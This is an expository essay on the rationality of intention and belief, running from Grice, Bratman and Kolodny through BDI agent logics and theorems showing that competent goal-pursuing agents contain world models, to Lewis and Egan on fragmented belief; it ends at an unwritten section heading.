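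Paul Grice defended a close connection between intention and belief in 1971. He imagined a man who says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. His listener can fairly complain that he should have said, "I intend to go if I'm not in prison."

Donald Davidson, however, argues in his 1978 essay *Intending* that a person can intend to do something without believing that he will do it. In his example, a man is trying to make ten legible copies by writing on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets, which transfer his writing to the pages below if he presses hard enough. He is not confident that the pressure is reaching the tenth copy, but if all ten turn out to be legible, he made them intentionally. Davidson also doubts that people could avoid the problem by adding conditions to their intentions, since nobody can list everything that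 might go wrong.

A defender of Grice can answer that the man intends only to press hard, or to try to make ten copies. But if he lifts the stack, finds the sixth copy faint and presses harder, he is adjusting his actions to the goal of making ten copies, as we would expect of someone who intends to make them.

Bratman took a position between these two. Under his asymmetry thesis, it is irrational to intend something while believing that one won't do it, but not irrational to intend it while having no belief either way. In one of his examples, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that once he is on his bicycle he may ride past it without thinking. His intention is reasonable, although he would be unwise to promise someone a book from the shop that evening. Similarly, the carbon copier can intend to make ten copies but shouldn't make further plans that depend on having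 all ten.

### Design rules for software

In the late 1980s, AI researchers began to use Bratman's theory to design programs. A belief–desire–intention architecture stores a program's information about the world as beliefs, its goals as desires and the plans it has adopted as intentions. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on such programs, describes them as revising their intentions to keep those intentions consistent with one another and with the programs' beliefs.

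The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque presented principles of this kind as specifications for artificial agents. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. On their definition, as Meyer and colleagues set it out, an agent intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It prefers that the result will eventually be true.
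- It believes that the result is not true yet.
- It will keep the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is out of reach.
- It believes that it will perform some action after which the result is true.

Under the last condition, an agent can intend only what it believes it will bring about. Meyer and colleagues describe this as a belief that the agent *can* achieve the result, but their formula requires a belief that it *will*. The logic represents an agent's beliefs as the set of possible worlds compatible with them, each with only one future, and the agent believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. The carbon copier's beliefs allow for worlds in which the tenth copy is illegible, so under this condition he doesn't intend to make ten legible copies.

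Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead gave each world a branching future, where the branches represent the actions open to the agent. Their logic labels successful and failed attempts separately. An agent may have a goal only if every world it considers possible contains at least one branch on which it achieves the goal, and it may intend only what is already one of its goals. The carbon copier meets these conditions as long as he believes he can produce ten copies. Rao and Georgeff say that the agent "need not believe she will ever reach" the point at which the goal is achieved.

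| What the agent believes | Bratman | Cohen and Levesque | Rao and Georgeff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will succeed | May intend | May intend | May intend |
| I may or may not succeed | May intend | May not intend | May intend |
| I will fail, though success is possible | May not intend | May not intend | May intend |
| Success is impossible | May not intend | May not intend | May not intend |

Neither logic matches Bratman's thesis in every row. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, acknowledge that theirs captures only a weak form of the thesis. They chose this form partly because it handles side effects better. For example, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that this always hurts, doesn't thereby intend to be in pain. Cohen and Levesque's logic handles some cases of this kind, but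 it requires agents to adopt as a goal anything they believe is inevitable. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can believe that the sun will rise without making that a goal.

Consistency at one moment does not determine how long an agent should keep an intention, so Rao and Georgeff define three policies. Suppose a repair robot intends to replace a pump and finds that a bolt has seized. A blindly committed robot keeps the intention until it believes it has replaced the pump. A single-minded robot also gives up if it no longer believes that replacing the pump is possible. An open-minded robot keeps the intention as long as replacing the pump is still one of its goals, so it would stop if its owner decided to scrap the machine.

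They then prove that a single-minded agent will eventually believe that it has done what it intended, provided that it performs only actions it intends and keeps believing that success is possible. To prove that the agent really succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, including its beliefs about the future. They admit that real agents often can't meet this assumption. The proof also concerns idealised agents. Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) reports that researchers had developed the formal theories and the working programs in parallel, with little or no connection between them.

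### Kolodny's challenge

An engineer can build a consistency rule into a program because it is useful. Many philosophers have made the stronger claim that a person who breaks such a rule is irrational whatever the consequences. The philosopher Niko Kolodny asked in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) what reason anyone has to meet such a requirement, and in *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008) he argued that consistency between intentions isn't a separate requirement.

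A traveller might intend to catch the 7 a.m. train and to give a talk, while believing that she cannot do both. If the talk matters more, she has a reason to drop her plan to catch the train. If she has no good evidence that the two clash, she has a reason to give up that belief. Once she has the beliefs and intentions that her reasons support, the conflict disappears, and a separate requirement to be consistent would add nothing.

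The instruction could even mislead her, because she would satisfy it equally well by dropping the wrong attitude. The same problem can arise in software. In *A Coherence-Driven approach to Action Selection*, Joseph, Sierra and Schorlemmer propose a program that chooses its beliefs, desires and intentions together so that they fit as well as possible. The program links pairs of items with weights from −1 to 1, and it satisfies a negative link by accepting one item and rejecting the other. If a robot's belief that its battery is low conflicts with its intention to cross the factory, the program can satisfy the negative link between them by rejecting the belief. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that their program may discard beliefs that contradict a decision, though they expect beliefs supported by many other items to survive.

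Ties are harder for Kolodny to explain. Suppose the traveller has equally good reasons to take the 7 a.m. and the 9 a.m. trains. Her reasons permit her to intend either, so it is less obvious what is wrong with intending both. A defender of Kolodny can say that intending both is bad because of its consequences. Once the traveller intends to take one train, she has a reason not to intend to take the other, since she would only waste money on a ticket.

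### Núñez's cases

Carlos Núñez attacks the requirements more directly, with examples of people who break them and seem entirely sensible. His argument relies on the fact that we can believe something outright without being certain of it. In one example, he believes his blood type is O-positive because several doctors have told him so. If a student conducting a survey asks his blood type, he simply answers. If a paramedic asks before a transfusion and offers a $10 test, he should take the test. If his credence is 0.99, he should skip the test only if a wrong answer would cost him less than $1,000. His belief is the same both times, but when the paramedic asks, he should act on his credence.

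In another of Núñez's cases, a fisherman at sea hears that a storm is coming. He will survive only if he reaches the shore before it hits. As an experienced sailor, he believes he won't make it in time, though he sees a slight chance. He starts the motor and heads for land. He therefore intends to reach the shore in time while believing he won't, which even Bratman's asymmetry thesis rules out.

The next case is a counterexample to the requirement that intentions be consistent with one another. A doctor's patient will die without a certain drug. The doctor believes that any dose below 0.5 ml would be too weak to help and that any larger dose would be lethal, but there is a very slight chance that a larger dose would save the patient. She intends both to save the patient and to give the larger dose, although she believes that it will kill the patient. She is right to try, since the patient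 will certainly die otherwise.

A zoo vet breaks means–end coherence in a similar way. She intends to save a newborn gorilla and believes he will die unless she gives him an organ from his sibling. She wants to spare the sibling, so she instead tries an experimental treatment that has a slight chance of working.

One objection to these examples is that the fisherman intends only to try to reach the shore. Núñez replies that the fisherman treats reaching it as a settled goal, refuses to stop for more fish because that would make him late, and works out how to get there. Philosophers usually identify intentions by these dispositions. Núñez accepts that someone who is sure of the requirements could use his cases to argue for a different theory of belief, on which the fisherman doesn't really believe that he will fail.

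The doctor's credences can be coherent, and she acts on them. If the larger dose has a 2 per cent chance of saving the patient and every alternative has none, giving it maximises expected utility. Her intentions conflict only with her outright beliefs, and this does no harm because she isn't using those beliefs to decide.

Núñez keeps the consistency requirements but suggests that they should apply to whatever an agent assumes when deciding what to do, whether or not she believes it. If the doctor deliberated on the assumption that the dose would kill the patient, it would be irrational to intend both to give it and to save the patient.

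### Bratman's reply

Bratman had already distinguished what an agent believes from what she takes for granted in planning. His 1992 paper on acceptance describes someone who is equally confident that a chair and a tall ladder are sound. She takes the chair's soundness for granted when she plans to sit down, but she checks the ladder before climbing it because a fall would be much worse. Requirements on what she takes for granted in each context would allow both attitudes, and would be close to those Núñez proposes.

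Bratman had two replies to Kolodny. The first is that plans are useful to agents with limited time, and an agent benefits from planning only if it is generally disposed to keep its plans consistent. But a generally useful habit may be pointless on a particular occasion, and Kolodny can ask why the agent should follow it then.

Bratman's second defence, in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), is meant to answer that question. A person governs her own life only if her plans settle where she stands. If the traveller intends both to catch the train and to give a talk that she believes would make her miss it, her plans don't settle where she stands on that Saturday. The same is true of someone who intends an end but not the means she believes she must now intend. Bratman concludes that anyone who can govern herself, and has reason to, has a reason to meet the requirements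 in each case, although other reasons may outweigh it.

This reply works only for agents with a reason to govern themselves. It would not persuade someone who doubts that self-governance has any value beyond what it helps people achieve, and it gives no obvious reason for a repair robot to be consistent. The first defence is enough for the robot, because if it reserves the same spare pump for two machines, one of the repairs will fail, whether or not we call the robot irrational.

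### Complex agents and self-undermining action

The philosopher Nicholas Shea develops this practical argument for agents in general in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025). He starts by distinguishing two ways of ascribing goals and beliefs. An observer can ascribe them because they make sense of a pattern of behaviour, as with as-if beliefs, which works only if the behaviour is fairly consistent. If they are instead states stored inside the agent, nothing guarantees that they fit together, so the agent needs something else to keep it from working against itself.

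Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of his friends, who will think less of him if he gorges himself. He has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way. If he puts his reputation first at one moment and food first the next, he may end up both hungry and embarrassed, however well he works out how to pursue each goal. This can happen even if all his beliefs are true and consistent, because the problem is that his ranking of the goals keeps changing.

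Shea uses "coherence" loosely, to mean that an agent's actions shouldn't undermine one another. He argues that as the mechanisms by which an agent chooses and controls its behaviour become more complex, the risk that one action will defeat the purpose of another grows, and so does the need for mechanisms that prevent it. A thermostat with a single target has no second goal to undermine, whereas an agent with ten goals has forty-five pairs that might conflict. Shea doesn't demand perfect coherence, and says that substantial incoherence is normal in people. His claim is a philosophical one about how agents work, and he doesn't measure how much self-undermining a given agent can tolerate.

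## Whether doing many tasks well requires a model of the world

A thermostat can keep a room warm without information about how radiators heat air. An agent with many goals has more to keep track of, and many researchers think it needs a world model. If they are right, we can learn something about an agent's beliefs from its competence alone, because a world model amounts to a set of credences about the consequences of actions.

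### Acting without a stored model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the best-known critic of this idea. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he rejected designs in which one part of a robot builds a description of its surroundings and another part uses it to decide what to do. His own robots consisted of units that worked in parallel, each linking perception directly to action. One unit might steer the robot away from obstacles while another steers it toward the far side of the room. Brooks reported that his robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices.

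Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a chair whenever it needs to has little use for a stored record of the chair's location, which would be wrong as soon as someone moved the chair. Brooks later complained that critics thought he opposed all representation. A historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him objecting to the assumption that a machine needs an "objective model of the world with individuated entities, tracked and identified over time".

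People also use the world in place of memory. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) cites the finding that even master Tetris players rapidly rotate falling pieces on the screen, although they could rotate them in their heads. But looking at the world only shows how things are now, so a robot can't find out by looking what would happen if it pressed a button.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, can also do without a stored model. A model-based program learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. A model-free program learns directly which actions bring the most reward. For example, suppose the repair robot is model-free, its vibration gauge is right 80 per cent of the time, and the pump causes half of all breakdowns in the factory. Calling the engineer is again worth 5. The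 robot tries both actions many times and stores the average result for each reading. On a high reading, replacing the pump averages 8 and calling the engineer 5. On a low reading, the averages are 2 and 5. The robot then chooses the action with the higher average for the reading it gets.

An observer who knows that replacing a faulty pump is worth 10 can divide 8 by 10 and infer that a high reading makes a faulty pump 80 per cent likely. The model-free robot can't do this, because it never stored the 10. If the value of replacing a faulty pump falls to 6, a model-based robot multiplies 6 by 0.8, gets 4.8 and starts calling the engineer on high readings. The model-free robot keeps replacing pumps until new results bring its average down from 8 to below 5. It does well at the task it practised but adapts slowly when the task changes.

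Researchers don't always agree about what counts as a world model. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers use the term for video generators, simulators and predictors of many kinds, and that some would say a policy contains a model implicitly. Zhu thinks a policy can be learned without explicit modelling, but that it often has to capture relevant parts of the environment to work.

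### Models that leave things out

Even an agent that plans with a model may not need an accurate one. Suppose the probabilities of a faulty pump, valve and sensor are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but the robot's model gives 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The robot can either replace the pump or call the engineer, who can fix anything. Under both sets of probabilities, replacing the pump is worth 2 on average and calling the engineer is worth 5. The robot therefore calls the engineer, as it would with an accurate model, even though its model is badly wrong about valves and sensors.

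Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a model value-equivalent to the real environment. For a given set of policies and rewards, it yields the same values as the true probabilities. It needs to preserve only the distinctions that affect those values. Likewise, incoherent credences do not affect a planner's choices if it never uses them.

Lu, Wu and colleagues make a similar point in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) about programs that carry out tasks on websites. Whether such a program completes a purchase may depend on a single step, such as logging in, selecting the right version of a product or submitting the order. It can still complete the purchase if it is wrong about parts of the site it never uses. Lu and colleagues write that agents often succeed "despite having a completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics".

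An agent with many tasks can safely ignore fewer distinctions, so a model that is good enough for one set of tasks can fail when someone adds another. Suppose the robot receives some spare valves, and that fitting one is worth 10 if the current valve is faulty and 0 otherwise. The true expected value of replacing the valve is 6, but in the robot's model it is 0. The robot therefore calls the engineer, which has an expected value 1 lower than replacing the valve.

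### The tiger problem

An agent sometimes can't observe the fact that its choice depends on, so it has to remember what it has learned so far. In the tiger problem, a standard example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen for the tiger, which loses it 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time.

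A simple policy is to keep listening until one side leads by two reports, then open the other door. The agent can follow this policy using a counter with only five states, from −2 to 2. The counter starts at 0, goes up by one when the agent hears the tiger on the left, and down by one when it hears the tiger on the right. The agent opens the right-hand door at 2 and the left-hand door at −2.

The counter contains no probabilities, but it keeps all the relevant information from the reports. Each report from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.67. Each report from the right divides them by the same number, so opposite reports cancel out. The posterior, the credence that results from conditionalizing on the reports, therefore depends only on how many more reports have come from one side than the other.

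| Lead for the left | Posterior that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 9.4 |

With this policy, the agent listens 2.7 times on average and makes about 4.0 a round after deductions for listening. Waiting for a lead of three would raise this to about 5.2 but require a counter with seven states.

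In the theory of problems with hidden states, a belief state is a probability for each hidden state given everything the agent has observed and done. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes a learned system's memory as an approximation to such a state. The tiger counter is more than an approximation, because anyone who knows the starting odds and the accuracy of the reports can convert its position into the exact posterior probabilities. The counter is also a belief state in Poole and Mackworth's sense, since they use the term for whatever an agent remembers.

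But converting the counter's lead into a credence requires facts that aren't in the counter. If the reports were only 60 per cent accurate, a lead of two would justify a credence of only 0.69, and opening the door would lose 24 on average. An agent with the same counter would open it anyway. It would also ignore a change in the stakes. If the penalty for finding the tiger were only 1, the agent would do better to open a door after the first report, but it would still wait for a lead of two.

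The credence of 0.97 is therefore an as-if belief. If the agent also adjusted its stopping point whenever the accuracy or the stakes changed, it would be more natural to describe the counter as part of a belief state, because the agent would then be using its count as a credence is used, to choose well in different problems.

The counter's answers about the two doors can't conflict, since both come from the same number. An agent this simple is coherent because it has only one record.

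### An agent that can pursue many goals

Early attempts to prove that competent agents need models had difficulty with agents that do only one thing. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which is supposed to show that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. But the theorem counts a policy as a model even if it takes the same action in every state.

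*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) instead considers an agent that can pursue many different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. For each action, the probabilities of moving from one state to another are fixed. The paper defines a world model as estimates of these probabilities, accurate to within some margin of error.

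A goal in this setting specifies states the agent must reach or actions it must take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either complete a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

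A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume that the policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action. They describe the agent's competence with two numbers, a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth *n*. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. Unlike Savage's theorem, this definition assumes nothing about preferences or rationality.

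Theorem 1 says that an observer can use the policy of any such agent to estimate every transition probability. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, and *n* is greater than 1, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or can handle deeper goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to a general agent. A designer can train an agent without building a model into it, but if the agent becomes competent enough, its policy will contain the information in a model anyway.

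### Reading probabilities off choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a stalled machine restarts half the time when the repair robot presses a button, and stalls again afterwards. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- raise its left arm, then press the button 50 times and have the machine restart at most *k* times
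- raise its right arm, then press the button 50 times and have the machine restart more than *k* times.

The robot can't influence how often the button works. It can only pick the more likely alternative at the start, and the observer can tell which one it picked from the arm it raises.

The observer repeats the question with different values of *k*. If *k* is 0, the first alternative succeeds only if the machine never restarts, so the robot raises its right arm. If *k* is 50, the first alternative is certain to succeed, so the robot raises its left arm. The robot switches arms at some value in between. A perfect robot would switch when *k* reaches 25, the median number of restarts, and the observer would divide 25 by 50 to get 0.5.

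An imperfect robot might switch a little early or late. The observer can infer only that the alternative it chooses is at least 1 − δ times as likely to succeed as the other. The two probabilities add up to 1, so with a failure rate of 0.1, the chosen alternative must have at least a 0.47 probability of success. Richens and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average, to show that if the robot switched too far from the true average number of restarts, one of its choices would have a probability below 0.47.

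Each press of the button requires two sub-goals, getting to the right state to press it and getting the specified result. With the choice of arm at the start, 50 presses make a goal of depth 101, and 5,000 presses make one of depth 10,001. The theorem then gives these limits on the error:

| True probability | Failure rate | Maximum depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
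| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Making the limit ten times smaller takes 100 times as many presses. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have fairly accurate information if it can pursue very deep goals. But the limit in the last row still allows an estimate of zero for something that happens one time in a hundred, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions and miss a rare accident. This matters if the accident is as harmful as the tiger.

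These limits are worst-case guarantees, and a particular set of choices can narrow the range further. For example, if a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 switches exactly at 25 out of 50, the true probability must be between about 0.485 and 0.515.

The procedure resembles Ramsey's method of measuring attitudes by finding the point at which someone switches between gambles. Ramsey's method measures the agent's own attitudes, which may be mistaken, but Richens and colleagues can recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent actually succeeds. The resemblance also suggests a weakness, since the goals in the proof are close to bets on how often an event will happen, and few practical tasks require a robot to press a button 50 times and get at most 25 restarts. The agent does not have to handle every goal up to depth *n* for the proof to work, but it does have to do well on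 a set of goals like these.

### What the experiments tested

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. Deeper goals helped much less when the agent had little knowledge to extract. Increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps.

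All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the conditions of Theorem 1. The procedure still recovered the probabilities well as long as an agent's average performance on deep goals was good.

However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to plan. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It provides no evidence that model-free agents acquire models, which only the proof supports.

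Theorem 2 shows why the goals need several steps. Suppose the robot can press a red button or a green one, and its only goal is for the machine to run at the next step. It needs to know which button is more likely to work, but not how likely. It should press red whether the probabilities for red and green are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for immediate goals doesn't limit what any transition probability could be. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so any policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

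### Knowledge of some parts of the world

Theorem 1 assumes one failure rate for every goal up to the maximum depth. Lu and colleagues show that this assumption becomes unrealistic as the depth increases. They consider deterministic agents that choose actions using only the goal and their current state. Unless such an agent is optimal, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small mistakes can compound. An agent that loses 1 per cent of its remaining chance of success at each of 100 steps has only 37 per cent of the best achievable chance.

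This is compatible with Theorem 1, which applies at a fixed depth. But an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 may not have the same rate at depth 10,001, so we can't conclude that its model must be ten times as accurate.

Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. If an agent does well on these goals, its estimate of the probability must be close to the true value, even if it is wrong about other transitions. For example, an agent could pass the test for a website's login page but fail it for the refunds page. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so the tester must already understand the environment.

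A complete set of transition probabilities would also leave some causal questions open. Suppose a machine's temperature and vibration always rise together. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue any goal in its environment without knowing which of two such variables affects the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. But the agent would need to know this to cope with changes to the machine. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model.

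### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 leaves out agents that choose at random and agents that can't see what state they are in. Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to both in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For random policies, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise chooses the likelier alternative half the time, so it always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the button. With a failure rate below one half, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative when the difference in likelihood is large enough, and the observer can look for the point at which its preference changes.

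The guarantee is looser than before. For *N* presses of the button, Cifuentes's limit on the error is

√[2P(1 − P)L ÷ N] + 2L ÷ (3N) + 1 ÷ N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ)].

With a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives about 0.12 for 50 presses, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent. For 5,000 presses it gives about 0.0093, compared with 0.0075.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the policy is deterministic. The observer asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the button works 10 per cent of the time. One success has a probability of 0.1, and 21 failures in a row have a probability of 0.109, so an optimal agent prefers the failures. The probability of 22 failures in a row is only 0.098, so the agent then prefers the single success. The observer can work out from this switch alone that the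 button's probability of working is between about 0.099 and 0.103.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It depends on defining goals by the true states, so that the agent can achieve one without knowing it, and on not penalizing the agent for taking a long time. The agent still needs to work out which alternative is more likely and choose it at the start, but it can then move at random without knowing where it is, since it will eventually reach the right state often enough.

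Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow progress carried a penalty. The result does fail in some environments if the goals refer to what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same, all policies produce the same observations, so an agent can be optimal for such goals without any information about the transition probabilities.

Cifuentes's result is about how the world changes, whereas the tiger counter tracks its current state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, addresses information about the current state. Researchers already knew that an agent can act optimally by using a belief state. Nayebi argues that an agent must have something like a belief state if it does well on average across a suitable range of predictions.

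The argument treats each prediction as a bet between two outcomes. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will find the tiger if it opens the left-hand door. If its memory is the same after a lead of two for the left as after a lead of two for the right, it must bet the same way in both cases. In one of them, it will have a 3 per cent chance of winning instead of 97 per cent. The agent can avoid such losses only if its memory distinguishes the two cases. The distinction matters less when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. If their probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, betting on the less likely outcome lowers the chance of winning from 52 to 48 per cent, a relative reduction of about 8 per cent.

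Nayebi's requirement concerns average performance, so it is easier to meet than a limit on every failure, and it applies to random policies too. But it doesn't cover distinctions that the bets never test. An agent that only faces the tiger problem needs to remember which side has more reports and how many more, but it can forget the order in which they came.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that has to infer which task or environment it is in because nobody tells it. Any information the agent acquires about the world must then be in its memory of what has happened. In the set-up of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, the agent receives its goal as an input, and the observer extracts the agent's world model by changing that input.

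### What this implies for coherence

None of these theorems requires the agent's beliefs to be coherent, but Theorem 1 limits how much the recovered estimates can disagree. Two estimates of the same probability that both meet the error bound can differ by at most twice that bound, because at worst one is too high by the full amount and the other too low. Richens and colleagues do not draw this inference from the theorem themselves. With a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimates could differ by up to 0.149 at depth 101 and 0.015 at depth 10,001.

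The same reasoning applies to the sum of two probabilities. Suppose pressing the button can only restart the machine or leave it stalled, and each result has a probability of 0.5. An observer who estimates the two probabilities separately at depth 101 might get 0.55 for each. Both estimates are within the bound, but they add to 1.1, and an agent that bet according to both would be open to a sure loss. Two estimates of 0.6 would not be possible, since an error of 0.1 exceeds the bound.

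As an agent becomes competent at deeper goals, the estimates therefore tend to become more coherent, but only because they get closer to the true probabilities. True probabilities are coherent, so estimates that are all close to them must be nearly coherent too. This applies only to the probabilities that the agent's goals test. An agent can also be more inconsistent about rare events than its overall competence might suggest. At depth 101, the estimate for an event with a probability of 0.01 could be zero by one method and more than twice the true value by another.

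Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem about the agent's own beliefs. It assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, rather than in the real environment. If the robot wrongly believes that the button works 70 per cent of the time and plans accordingly, the observer will recover something close to 0.7. This version assumes that the agent's actions follow from its beliefs. If the robot has an accurate model but plans badly, the procedure may not recover that model.

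The theorem does not show that an agent stores this information in one place or consults it in planning. A designer who knows that the button works half the time could give the robot a table listing which arm to raise for each value of *k* from 0 to 50. An observer would still recover a probability of about 0.5 from the robot's choices, even though the table has no entry for that probability and the robot doesn't calculate with it. Researchers have examined whether a network trained to navigate Manhattan stores such information in one place or consults it in planning.

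The designer could also give the robot two such tables, one for repair jobs and one for safety checks, each based on a separate estimate of how often the button works. If the estimates were 0.47 and 0.53, the robot could meet the conditions of Theorem 1 at depth 101 on both kinds of task, even though its two tables are inconsistent with each other.

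## The view that several partial belief states are enough

A robot with one table for repair jobs and another for safety checks can do well at both, even if the tables disagree about how often a button works. Some philosophers think people's beliefs are organised similarly. On this view, called fragmentation, a person has several partial belief states, or fragments, and consults each one only for some purposes. Each fragment is coherent, but the fragments may contradict one another.

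### Lewis's two maps of Princeton

The best-known example comes from David Lewis, who devised the sure-loss argument for updating. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he wrote that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway tracks nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the street and the tracks were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. In classical logic a contradiction implies every claim, so if Lewis had believed everything that followed from his beliefs, he would have believed that the Moon is made of cheese. He didn't, he explained, because he never used all three beliefs together.

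In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Andy Egan describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to one to reach the other. We can describe him as having two fragments of belief, one in which the street and the tracks both run east–west and another in which they both run north–south. Neither fragment contains a contradiction, so neither implies every claim, as a contradiction would.

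Egan argues that a single inconsistent belief state would not explain what Lewis did. Lewis acted sometimes like someone with one ordinary map of Princeton and sometimes like someone with another. He didn't act like someone who thought the town had an impossible layout, and it is hard to say how such a person would act. Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer. The philosopher Seth Yalcin suggested that it is more like an atlas, from which we choose a map for each purpose.

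In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker concluded from cases like this that all of a person's actions may be rational if each aims at something she wants and follows from a coherent picture of the world, even when different actions follow from different pictures. One of his later examples is a shrewd chess player who can't explain his strategy. In Egan's version, the player wins his own game while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about theirs. The player uses two fragments at the same time, so fragments can differ by task as well as by place.

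Coherence within each fragment does not protect an agent from a sure loss. Suppose that in each place Lewis has a credence of 0.9 in the layout he is using. On Nassau Street he would pay 0.90 for a ticket that returns 1 if the tracks run east–west. On the train he would pay 0.90 for a ticket that returns 1 if they run north–south. Together the tickets would cost him 1.80 and return at most 1. But this sure loss requires someone to sell him a ticket in each place, and his ordinary errands on Nassau Street may never require him to know which way the tracks run.

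### Recognising a fact without being able to retrieve it

One fragment may lack information that another has, without the two contradicting each other. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) compare this with a phone book and a reverse phone book, which contains the same listings sorted by number so that people can find the name that goes with a number. Human memory has similar limits. Their character Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he struggles to answer when someone asks who lives in 23-H.

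They represent Jack's state of mind with an access table. Each row lists a type of situation in which he might have to choose and the information available to him then.

In an example from Egan, Lucille has seen *The Sound of Music* but can't name the youngest von Trapp child when asked. If someone asks whether the name was Gretl, though, she immediately says yes. We can add numbers to the example. Suppose she is in a quiz that gives 10 points for a right answer, takes away 5 for a wrong one and gives nothing for a pass. When she has to produce the name herself, she spreads her credence evenly over ten names.

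| Question | Her credence that the name is Gretl | Expected score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the youngest child's name? | 0.1 | −3.5 for saying "Gretl" | Pass |
| Was the youngest child's name Gretl? | 0.95 | 9.25 for saying "yes" | Say "yes" |

Her decision threshold is one third in both rows. No single credence fits both choices, because it would have to be below one third for the first question and above one third for the second.

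Hearing a name in the second question doesn't tell her whether it is the right one. If the question had been whether the child's name was Heidi, she would have said no. So the objection that her credence rises because the question gives her new evidence doesn't work. She already had the information, and could use it to check an answer but not to find one.

### A decision theory with more than one set of credences

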